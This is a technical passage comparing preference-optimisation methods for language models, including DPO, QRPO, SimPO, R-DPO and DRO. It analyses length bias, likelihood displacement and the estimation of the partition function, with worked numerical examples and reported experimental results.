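Fisch and colleagues included both DPO and IPO in their length-skew experiment, but their oracle reward favours longer summaries, so the results do not show which loss leads to less length bias.

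### When both answers become less likely

A loss that depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards does not determine either reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and all other outputs together 80%. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other outputs |
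|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Policy 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

Both policies make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. But Policy 2 almost never gives the preferred answer, and it has moved most of the missing probability to outputs that no one has judged. The two policies also have the same loss under IPO and under REBEL.

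In practice, training on preferences can make the preferred answer less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) observed this in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO. The implicit reward of the preferred answers rose at first and then declined steadily. They explain that training on other examples tends to lower the probability of any particular answer, and that DPO does little to restore it once the margin between the preferred and rejected answers is wide enough. Other researchers have suggested that the model often represents the two answers in a pair so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

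This argument does not require the other outputs to be longer. They might tend to be, because there are many more possible long texts than short ones, but this is a guess. The evidence for a link with length comes from the method Guo and colleagues developed to prevent the problem.

They begin by splitting the DPO loss into two terms. For a single prompt, the following loss has the same gradient as DPO's, averaged over all pairs of answers:

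$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a randomly chosen other answer, minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The first term treats each answer separately and raises the probability of those that win more than half of their comparisons. The second does not depend on the labels and penalises any difference in implicit reward between two answers, which keeps the policy near the reference.

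If the second term covered every possible answer, it would also limit how far the labelled answers could move together relative to all the others. DPO computes the term only for the labelled pair, which removes this limit.

Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) restores it approximately by treating all unlabelled outputs as one additional answer. Their total probability is easy to compute, because it is one minus the probability of the labelled answers. PRO then adds two comparisons to the original one, winner against the rest and loser against the rest, and counts both as ties. The rest has a probability of almost one under both policies, so Guo and colleagues set its implicit reward to zero. The loss for a pair becomes

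$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\tfrac12\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_y)+\log\sigma(-\hat r_y)\big]$$

The added terms pull each implicit reward towards zero. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the winner's implicit reward is about 0.76 and the loser's about −0.76.

Guo and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and tracked answer length during training. With DPO, answers grew sharply longer while the win rate fell, whereas both stayed close to their values at the first evaluation with PRO. The judge's criteria included conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the longer answers may explain part of DPO's fall in win rate.

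The result supports a connection between DPO's loss and length, because both methods used the same pairs and labels. It does not show that likelihood displacement is the cause, because PRO also gives the margin a finite target, about 1.5 for a single pair, which could have stopped the growth in length without any change in the absolute probabilities.

KTO provides some evidence that displacement is not the only cause. It trains on single answers with a binary signal, so its loss does not depend only on differences within pairs, yet its average answer grew from 113.6 tokens to 235.6 in the same experiment. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's loss becomes too flat to correct an answer's probability once it has fallen far.

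### Which properties fit the observed bias

Matrenok and colleagues found strong length bias with DPO and much less with REBEL and QRPO, so a property that all three methods share cannot by itself explain the difference.

| Property | DPO | IPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward is a sum over tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss depends only on the difference between two answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
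| Loss keeps falling as the margin widens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signal is binary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

REBEL both sums over tokens and depends on differences, so neither property alone can explain the pattern. The unlimited margin and the binary signal both fit it. IPO, which has a binary signal but a limited margin, is the only one of the four methods in the table that has one without the other.

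The unlimited margin could also amplify the effect of summing over tokens. If DPO moves the policy further from the reference than REBEL does, its log-ratios per token will tend to be larger. Raising them from 0.03 to 0.06 in the first example increases the longer answer's lead from 0.6 to 1.2. DPO would then show a steeper length slope even if it had learned nothing false about length from the labels.

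### Repairs that correct for length

Several variants of DPO change how length enters the loss. The simplest is R-DPO, the length-penalised version from Park and colleagues, which adds a multiple of the length difference to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(d+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The added term accounts for the part of the preference due to length, so the policy learns less from a pair in which the longer answer was preferred. With $\alpha=0.005$ and a difference of 200 tokens, the term is 1. At the start of training, the pair's weight is 0.27 if the longer answer was preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one was, compared with 0.5 in DPO.

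SamPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, sums the log-ratios over the same number of tokens in both answers. If one answer has 100 tokens and the other 300, it computes the margin from all 100 tokens of the shorter answer and 100 drawn at random from the longer one. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.03, both implicit rewards are 0.3, so the longer answer has no advantage. Averaging the log-ratios would have the same effect here, but Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because it preserves the variation between tokens. In their test, sampling gave a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%, compared with 14.5% for averaging.

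LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, reduces the influence of the longer answer's tokens that extend past the length of the shorter one. It multiplies their log-probabilities by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example, $\alpha=0.5$ halves the longer answer's lead from 0.6 to 0.3, while $\alpha=0$ removes it and $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and report answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's and better benchmark results. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO.

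SimPO averages over tokens and drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. In this loss, raising every token's log-probability equally no longer favours the longer answer. It still favours the longer answer in the implicit reward as researchers usually measure it, because that reward is a sum over tokens. So the steep length slope that Matrenok and colleagues found for SimPO is weaker evidence against the token-sum explanation than it seems.

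Lu and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same UltraFeedback data. The win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval.

| Method | TÜLU 2 13B: tokens | TÜLU 2 13B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: tokens | Llama 3 8B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |
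| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |

On TÜLU 2, all three repairs shortened answers relative to DPO, but only SamPO also improved the win rate. Compared with DPO, SamPO reduced the average answer length from 250 tokens to 113 on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, but increased it from 54 to 70 on summaries of Reddit posts. SimPO's answers to the dialogues averaged only 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!".

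### A test on human preferences

Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO and SamPO on MultiPref, a set of human comparisons that records which annotator made each judgement. They used 30,847 judgements from 227 annotators. In 59% of these, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and annotators preferred the longer answer 73% of the time.

Their own method, BA-DPO, also adds a length term to the margin, but learns its size from the data:

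$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(d+\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\big]$$

For length, $\delta$ is 1 for an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta$ represents the annotators' bias towards longer answers. It can be the same for every annotator, as in the table below, or vary between them. This choice made little difference to the policy.

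Besides answer length, they measured how well each policy's implicit reward predicted judgements kept out of training. The "gap" in the table is the accuracy on pairs with a clear length difference minus the accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A large positive gap suggests that the policy relies on length.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Qwen2.5 0.5B: gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Llama 3.1 8B: gap |
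|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha=0.005$ | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |

SamPO made the small model's answers longer than DPO did. For the larger model, the difference was within the variation between training runs. The way DPO's gradient weights each pair may explain the small model's longer answers. When log-ratios are positive, summing them over tokens gives a longer winner an extra margin, which reduces the weight of that pair. SamPO removes this extra margin, so the policy may learn more from pairs in which the longer answer won.

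R-DPO kept answers shortest but overcorrected. Its negative gap means that it predicted the annotators' choices less accurately when the answers differed clearly in length, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that it had learned to prefer the shorter answer in those pairs. The form of the penalty may explain this. The longer answer's win rate of 73% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry advantage of about 1, and the advantage was almost the same in pairs with a two- or threefold length difference. R-DPO's penalty, however, grows in proportion to the difference in tokens. With $\alpha=0.005$ it reaches 1 at 200 tokens, so it removes more than the whole advantage in pairs with a larger difference.

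With the published setting, $\alpha=0.02$, the penalty at 200 tokens is 4. At the start of training, pairs in which the shorter answer won therefore have about 55 times the weight of pairs in which the longer one won. The small model's answers fell sharply to 138 tokens, and a larger share of them contained Markdown formatting than under DPO, so penalising length may have increased the use of formatting.

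BA-DPO removed about half the length that DPO added. We can't tell from the judgements alone whether it should have removed more. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same judgements are equally consistent with longer answers being better and with all annotators sharing a bias towards them. Deciding how much of the longer answers' advantage to keep therefore requires other information.

On this dataset, the reliance on length came largely from the labels, although the loss may have amplified it. BA-DPO keeps DPO's token sum, logistic loss and dependence on differences, and its small model ended as far from the reference as DPO's, at 0.033 per token. Yet it removed most of the gap by accounting for the length advantage in the labels.

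A comparison with formatting gives some support for amplification. Annotators favoured answers with Markdown about as strongly as they favoured longer ones, at odds of 2.7 to 1. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's average answer but raised its use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between runs. One would expect this if the loss favoured length in particular. But only 26% of the judgements compared an answer with Markdown to one without it, so the policy also had fewer chances to learn the preference for Markdown.

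### Keeping the loss and changing the data

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) study training in rounds, in which a model learns from labelled pairs of its own answers. They attribute the bias to the binary label, which records which answer won but not why. The most common reasons for winning can therefore crowd out the others, and the imbalance grows with each round.

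Their method tries to keep the mix of reasons constant:

1. GPT-4o looks at 10,000 labelled pairs and infers which features decided each preference, such as clarity, conciseness or tone.
2. A classifier learns to predict suitable features for new prompts. An adjustment then makes their overall frequencies match those in the original data.
3. Another language model turns the chosen features into written instructions, which the policy receives together with the prompt when it writes its answers.
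4. The policy's implicit reward labels the better answer, and the policy trains on the pairs with DPO.

Kim and colleagues report that their method shows less length bias over the rounds than other online methods, although they did not design it for that purpose. The method still uses the DPO loss, which suggests that better control of the data can reduce length bias without a new loss. However, some of the written instructions ask for concise answers, so part of the effect may come from telling the model to be brief.

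## Training on one scored answer at a time

DPO, IPO and REBEL use pairs of answers to cancel the partition function $Z(x)$. A method that trains on single answers can't do this, so QRPO replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's answers, which makes $Z(x)$ easy to compute. But ranking discards the distances between rewards, so QRPO can also introduce length bias.

### Why single answers need Z(x)

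The equation between reward and optimal policy suggests a simple regression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\Big(R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The first two terms are the target for the answer's implicit reward. An answer should become more likely than under the reference policy if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, and less likely if its reward is below. An error in this threshold shifts the targets of all answers to the prompt. With $\beta=0.1$, a threshold that is 0.1 too low raises every answer's target probability to 2.7 times the correct value, which no policy can achieve because probabilities sum to one.

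The sum in $Z(x)$ weights each possible text by its reference probability, so it is an average over the reference policy's answers:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)\big]$$

Matrenok and colleagues point out that this average depends only on the distribution of the rewards, not on the texts themselves. A developer could therefore estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them and averaging the exponentials, but rare high rewards dominate the average.

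Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\beta=0.1$. A reward of 0 adds 1 to the sum, while a reward of 3 adds about $10^{13}$. Most of the true average comes from rewards near 10, which the reference policy reaches about once in $10^{23}$ answers. A developer who sampled 1,000 answers would typically estimate the threshold $\beta\log Z(x)$ at about 2.5, but its true value is 5. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ answers per prompt (their formula gives $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$).

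This number depends on the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation $\sigma$ to $\beta$. If rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy's average reward is $\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations above the reference policy's. At the example's ratio of 10, the reference policy would therefore practically never write the optimal policy's typical answers. At a ratio of 1.5, about 850 answers per prompt would be enough to estimate $\log Z(x)$ with a standard error of 0.1, which is still a lot but not impossible.

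### Replacing the reward with its quantile

If the developer knew the distribution of the reference rewards, they could calculate $Z(x)$ exactly. QRPO transforms the rewards so that their distribution is always the same. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\big]$$

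If the rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, 30% of its answers have a quantile of 0.3 or less, whatever the original scores looked like. The average of the exponentials is then a simple integral:

$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

This constant is the same for every prompt. With $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training, the regression becomes the QRPO loss:

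$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-[\,R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $Z_q$ is about 2,200 and the threshold $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77. An answer's target is its quantile minus this threshold, and the log-ratio that the policy should reach is the target divided by $\beta$. The table shows the targets for answers compared with 20 reference answers.

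| Reference answers that score no higher | Quantile | Target implicit reward | New probability relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 82% |
| 9 of 20 | 0.45 | −0.32 | 4% |
| 0 of 20 | 0.00 | −0.77 | 0.05% |

Even the best answers should become at most about $1/\beta$ times as likely. The optimal policy's answers have an average quantile of about $1-\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ they score higher than a random reference answer about 90% of the time. Matrenok and colleagues describe this policy as close to best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=1/\beta+1$. At $\beta=0.1$, a developer could get similar results without training by drawing 11 answers from the reference policy and keeping the highest-scoring one.

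### The algorithm and its noise

QRPO does most of its work before training:

1. The developer collects prompts with one or more answers each, from any source, and computes each answer's reward and its probability under the reference policy.
2. The reference policy writes some further answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 per prompt. These answers can also serve as training data.
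3. The quantile of each training answer is estimated as the share of the scores from step 2 that are no higher than its own.
4. Gradient descent minimises the QRPO loss on single answers. Since $e^{1/\beta}$ is very large for typical values of $\beta$, the implementation uses the approximation $\beta\log Z_q\approx 1+\beta\log\beta$.

QRPO avoids the error in $Z(x)$ but introduces one in the quantile. With $n$ reference answers and a true quantile of $q$, the standard error of the estimated quantile is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For $q=0.9$ and $n=20$ this is 0.067, which becomes 0.67 in the log-ratio when $\beta=0.1$. An answer that should become 3.7 times as likely could easily get a target of 1.9 or 7.2 times instead.

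Matrenok and colleagues argue that this noise is far smaller than the noise from estimating $Z(x)$. But they compare the two at the same $\beta$, even though their example rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and quantiles have a standard deviation of 0.29. For normally distributed rewards, QRPO's optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ raises the average reward by about 1.5 standard deviations. Training on the rewards themselves gives the same increase when $\sigma/\beta=1.5$. In that case, their formula gives an error of about 0.65 in $\log Z(x)$ from 20 answers, almost the same as QRPO's 0.67. The formula is rough for so few answers, but it suggests that QRPO's advantage is much smaller when both methods change the policy equally. Quantiles are still safer when a few rewards are extremely high, or when the spread of rewards varies between prompts.

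With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. The estimate is still correct on average, and predicting the average minimizes squared loss, so the errors can cancel out over many similar prompts. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference answer per prompt on one of their two chat datasets and three on the other. They found that a few reference answers were enough when a stronger model had written the training data, but that performance improved steadily with more reference answers when the starting model had written it.

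### When most answers become less likely

Unlike the losses for pairs, QRPO has a separate target for each answer, which determines whether that answer becomes more or less likely. The quantile above which an answer should become more likely depends on $\beta$. It is 0.77 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.95 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.001$, so only about the top 23%, 5% and 1% of the reference policy's answers are above it.

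Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a preference dataset in which the average quantile was 0.91 for chosen answers and 0.45 for rejected ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With $\beta$ of 0.01 or less, both became less likely, as expected from the thresholds.

So likelihood displacement can be a correct step towards the optimal policy, but it is risky because the loss does not control which other answers gain the lost probability. At small values of $\beta$, Matrenok and colleagues saw the policy improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. Yet their best chat results came from $\beta=0.0003$. At that value, an answer with a quantile of 0 has a target log-ratio of about −3,300, which no training run would reach. With a target this low, the squared loss hardly limits how far training lowers the probability of a poor answer,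 even though the target is finite.

For large training projects, they recommend a higher $\beta$ and several rounds, each using the latest policy as the new reference. They show that $N$ rounds with $\beta$ lead to the same optimal policy as one round with $\beta/N$. However, they assume in the proof that the reward stays the same, and quantiles change with the reference policy. If the developer recomputes the quantiles for each new reference, two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ can make the best answers 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for one round at $\beta=0.05$.

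### What the quantile keeps and discards

Quantiles preserve the order of the answers to a prompt and show how rare each score is. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change their quantiles. QRPO is therefore suitable for Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and $\beta$ has the same meaning for every reward model.

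Converting scores to quantiles loses the distances between them. If three reference answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90, their quantiles are ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so the gaps of 0.01 and 0.39 both become ⅓. An answer that scores above all the reference answers gets a quantile of 1, no matter how much better it is. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the policy is much better than its reference.

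QRPO's signal is less absolute than its description suggests. Each training example contains one answer, but the answer's quantile is the probability that the reward model scores it at least as high as a random answer from the reference policy. Apart from ties, this is a win rate, which a developer could estimate from binary comparisons alone.

This connects QRPO to IPO, which aims to maximise the policy's win rate against a fixed source of answers, minus the KL penalty. If that source is the reference policy and the answer with the higher reward-model score always wins, IPO and QRPO have the same optimal policy. Although IPO's target is ½ for every pair, an answer that appears in many pairs wins some and loses others, and the best fit to all the pairs reproduces the differences between the answers' quantiles. But each answer usually appears in only one or a few pairs, so QRPO can learn from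 a much more precise estimate of the win rate than IPO can.

### The 80/20 example with quantiles

In the earlier 80/20 example, longer answers usually score slightly higher but sometimes much lower, so their average advantage is zero. To apply QRPO to this example, suppose half of the reference policy's answers are short and have a reward of 0, and half are long.

| Answer | Share of reference answers | Reward | Quantile |
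|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rambling | 10% | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| Short | 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Long and useful | 40% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The average reward is zero for both lengths. The average quantile is 0.60 for short answers and $0.8\times1.00+0.2\times0.10=0.82$ for long ones. Converting rewards to quantiles shrinks the large loss relative to the small gains, so long answers appear better on average.

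If a policy can use only length, the best compromise between a high quantile and a small KL divergence multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.22/\beta}$, or about 9 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO multiplied them by about a million, and REBEL left them unchanged. Part of the difference between QRPO and IPO comes from how QRPO treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give quantiles of 0.35 for short answers and 0.65 on average for long ones, a difference of 0.30, which equals the advantage IPO gives long answers.

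This example has only three reward values, so the quantiles are not uniform and the formula for $Z_q$ is inaccurate. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate formula for such cases. Using it would shift both average targets equally, so the difference between them would still be 0.22.

A policy that could detect rambling would produce the useful long answers and avoid the rambling ones. But the example shows that length bias can still occur when each answer gets a graded score.

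Developers can change the spacing of the quantiles by applying a function $f$ to them. The constant then becomes

$$Z_f=\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt$$

Matrenok and colleagues list several choices that keep this integral finite, including one that gives the rewards a normal distribution. With $f(t)=\log t$, bad answers receive very low values, and the optimal policy is exactly the best-of-$N$ policy with $N=1/\beta+1$. In the 80/20 example, the logarithm reduces the advantage of long answers from 0.22 to 0.05 because it restores some of the penalty for rambling. But the logarithm performed slightly worse than the plain quantile in their preliminary experiments. No fixed function can restore the original distances for every prompt, since different sets of scores can have the same quantiles.

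### QRPO in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes the use of QRPO at a larger scale, on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers generated ten reference answers per prompt. Because QRPO needs only the order of the answers, they could rank them differently depending on the prompt. For most prompts, they used scores from a reward model. For politically or morally controversial ones, another language model scored the answers and then ranked the best five by comparing them in pairs.

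For the ordinary prompts, they trained on two answers per prompt, one that scored above all ten reference answers and one that scored below their 20th percentile. Their quantiles are 1 and at most 0.2, so the signal was almost binary. They also trained models with DPO on the same pairs. QRPO and DPO performed similarly at 8 billion parameters, but QRPO did better at 70 billion. Selecting answers this way removed most of the detail in the scores, so that detail is unlikely to explain QRPO's advantage. The separate targets and the squared loss are more plausible explanations.

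The developers also divided $\beta$ by the answer's length, which improved both methods. In QRPO this changes the threshold as well as the scale of the log-ratio. With their $\beta=5$, the effective value is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.017 for a 300-token one, and the thresholds are 0.85 and 0.93. If both answers have a quantile of 0.90, the short one should become 2.7 times as likely, while the long one should fall to 15% of its former probability. If both score above all the reference answers, the short one should become 20 times as likely and the long one 60 times. A long answer therefore needs a higher quantile to gain probability, but gains more if it is among the very best.

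### Learning the constant with a second network

A year before QRPO, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, used the same regression without changing the rewards. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), treats the unknown threshold as a function $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ and trains a second network to predict it from the prompt:

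$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\Big(R(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

They prove that the optimal policy and the true threshold together are the only minimum of this loss, provided that the data cover every answer the reference policy can give. Real data fall far short of this. If each prompt has only one answer, setting $V(x)$ equal to that answer's reward makes the loss zero without changing the policy. In that case, DRO can learn only because the second network has to make similar predictions for similar prompts.

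DRO keeps the distances between rewards, so with an accurate $V(x)$ it would give long answers no advantage in the 80/20 example. An inaccurate $V(x)$ can cause large errors in the policy, since Richemond and colleagues' bound on the error in the log-probabilities is proportional to $1/\beta$. They also note that a single constant would be enough if the true threshold were the same for every prompt. QRPO makes the threshold the same for every prompt by using quantiles.

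In the DRO paper's tests, the trained policy beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons when $V(x)$ had its own network, but in only 55.5% when the policy and $V(x)$ shared one. Matrenok and colleagues did not test DRO against QRPO. They argue that training two networks together gives up the simplicity and stability of methods like DPO, and note that DRO has no open implementation.

### Binary labels and a shared threshold

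Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, which trains on single answers with binary labels. KTO does not estimate $Z(x)$. For a desirable answer, its loss is proportional to

$$1-\sigma(\hat r-z_0)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $z_0$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. For an undesirable answer, the sign inside the logistic function is reversed. KTO computes $z_0$ over a batch of examples, so all prompts in the batch have the same threshold. Richemond and colleagues object that the true threshold varies between prompts, so KTO can learn the wrong policy.

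One experiment compared DRO and KTO by training T5 models, an older family of Google language models, on answers from UltraFeedback, with PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with a model of 770 million parameters and in 57.5% with one of 3 billion. But DRO used the original scores, while KTO used labels that marked an answer as desirable if it scored above the batch average. DRO may have won because the scores were more detailed than the labels, because it estimated the threshold for each prompt, or both.

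Labels based on a batch average can also correlate with answer length. Suppose one prompt asks for a date, and its two answers have 20 and 30 tokens and score 0.4 and 0.3. Another asks for an essay, and its answers have 500 and 700 tokens and score 0.7 and 0.6. The average score is 0.5, so both dates are labeled undesirable and both essays desirable, even though the shorter answer is better for each prompt. A policy trained on these labels might learn to write longer answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt or using QRPO's quantile avoids this problem. DRO avoids it to the extent that $V(x)$ is accurate.

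### Estimating the constant from samples

For tasks with simple rewards, some researchers estimate $Z(x)$ directly. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, work on programming problems where an answer gets a reward of 0 if it passes all tests and −1 if it does not. If a share $S$ of the reference policy's answers pass, then

$$Z(x)=S+(1-S)\,e^{-1/\beta}$$

Cohen and colleagues estimate $S$ once per prompt, from 800 answers generated before training. This works much better than it would with normally distributed rewards because no score can be an extreme outlier, but the estimate can still be wrong when correct answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, a sample of 800 contains no correct answers 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, training should make a correct answer about 960 times as likely, but an estimate from a sample with no correct answers sets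 the target at 22,000 times. They report that their method solved more problems than PPO when the policy had ten attempts at each.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) also estimates the threshold from samples before training. The policy then writes one fresh answer per prompt and learns from that answer's reward minus the threshold. The estimate uses the logarithm of a sample average, which tends to be too low, so the training targets are slightly too high on average.

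Noise-contrastive alignment, a method from 2024 for training on explicit rewards, uses several scored answers to each prompt but a logistic loss instead of a squared one. Each answer has its own target for the implicit reward, which depends on the scores of all $K$ answers. With the usual scaling of the rewards, the loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}=\frac{\exp(R_i/\beta)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(R_j/\beta)}$$

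The denominator is an estimate of $Z(x)$ from $K$ answers. The method keeps the distances between rewards, but no answer can have a target above $K$ times its former probability, because each answer's own exponential is part of the average. With two answers that score 0.9 and 0.2, and $\beta=0.1$, the better one's target is almost exactly twice its former probability, whatever the true value of $Z(x)$.

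*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) introduces OAPL, a close relative of QRPO that has the same limit. OAPL samples a group of answers to each prompt, estimates the threshold from their rewards and fits the policy with a squared loss. The reference policy is the copy of the model that wrote the answers, and it can be somewhat older than the copy being trained. When $\beta$ is very large, the estimated threshold approaches the group's average reward, as in GRPO. When $\beta$ is very small, it approaches the group's highest reward, so almost every answer in the group has a target at or below zero. OAPL therefore trains on the rewards themselves, including the distances between them, but compares each answer with the others in its group.

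## The experiment that compared rewards and preferences for length bias

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL on general chat and programming problems, then examined the best chat policies for length bias. The implicit rewards of the DPO and SimPO policies, which had learned from binary preferences, rose with answer length, while those of the QRPO and REBEL policies rose much less. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that this happens because converting scores to preferences loses the robustness of the reward model. The experiment supports this explanation less well than it supports the difference in length bias.

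### Models, data and selection

The two starting models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and a version of Llama 3.1 8B from the Tülu 3 project. Both had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through RLHF or a similar stage.

The chat data came from two public datasets. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model. Its creators had ArmoRM score five answers to each prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. UltraFeedback has 61,135 training prompts with answers from many models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4, which also rated the answers. The version used here pairs the highest-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random.

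Matrenok and colleagues tried three kinds of pairs for each dataset: the dataset's own pairs, the best and worst of six answers written by the model itself, and two of those six chosen at random. They tested each kind with and without first doing supervised training on the dataset's preferred answers, which makes six data settings. Within each setting they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$. With two models and two datasets, this comes to 216 training runs per algorithm, and nine more runs on programming problems bring the total to 225.

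All four algorithms were trained on the same pairs of answers. DPO and SimPO used only the label showing which answer was better, REBEL used the difference between the two ArmoRM scores, and QRPO treated the two answers as separate examples, each with its own quantile. The labels also came from ArmoRM, except in UltraFeedback's own pairs, which GPT-4 had labeled.

Matrenok and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of runs. Studies in this field often tune some algorithms more than others, and they point out that the original SimPO study tried four times as many hyperparameter settings for SimPO as for DPO. They also split each test set of 2,000 prompts in half, using one half for validation and the other for the reported results. On the validation half, they first kept the data settings whose best checkpoint had an ArmoRM reward close to the highest, then narrowed these down by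 a length-controlled version of the reward.

### The length-controlled reward

This version of the reward uses the standardised length $\tilde L(x,y)$ introduced earlier, which is an answer's length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues standardise the reward in the same way and fit a straight line to reward against length, over all the answers of one trained policy. With $k$ for the slope of that line and $\sigma_R(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reference answers' rewards, the corrected reward is

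$$R_{\text{LC}}(x,y)=R(x,y)-k\,\tilde L(x,y)\,\sigma_R(x)$$

Suppose the reference answers to a prompt average 300 tokens, and their standard deviations are 100 tokens for length and 0.02 for reward. A 500-token answer that scores 0.190 has a standardised length of 2. If $k$ is 0.3, its corrected reward is 0.178. If $k$ is −0.3, because this policy's longer answers tend to score lower, the corrected reward is 0.202.

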